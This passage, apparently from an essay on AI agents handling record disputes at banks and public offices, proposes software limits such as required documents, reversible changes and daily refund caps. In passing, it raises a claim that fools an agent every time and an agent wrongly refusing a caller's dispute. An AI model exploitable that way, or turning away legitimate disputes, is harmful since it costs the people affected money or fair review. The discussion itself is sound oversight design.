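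As with access to accounts, software should enforce these limits. The tool that changes a date of birth could reject any request that doesn't include both the document and the result of the check. It should also save the old value so staff can reverse the change. A bank could cap its agent's daily refunds, which would limit the loss if someone found a claim that the agent always believed.

Banks and public offices should decide whether an agent may refuse disputes as carefully as they decide whether it may change records. An agent that can't change anything can still tell a caller that the record is correct and end the call, and for many people that will be the final decision. If only employees could refuse disputes, the agent could still settle clear cases in the person's favour and pass the rest to staff. For example, if it could safely grant 700 out of 1,000 disputes, staff would handle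 the other 300.

The drawback is that people with false claims would also take up employees' time. The agent could turn away people who kept coming back, as long as an employee had already checked their claims independently and they had nothing new to add.
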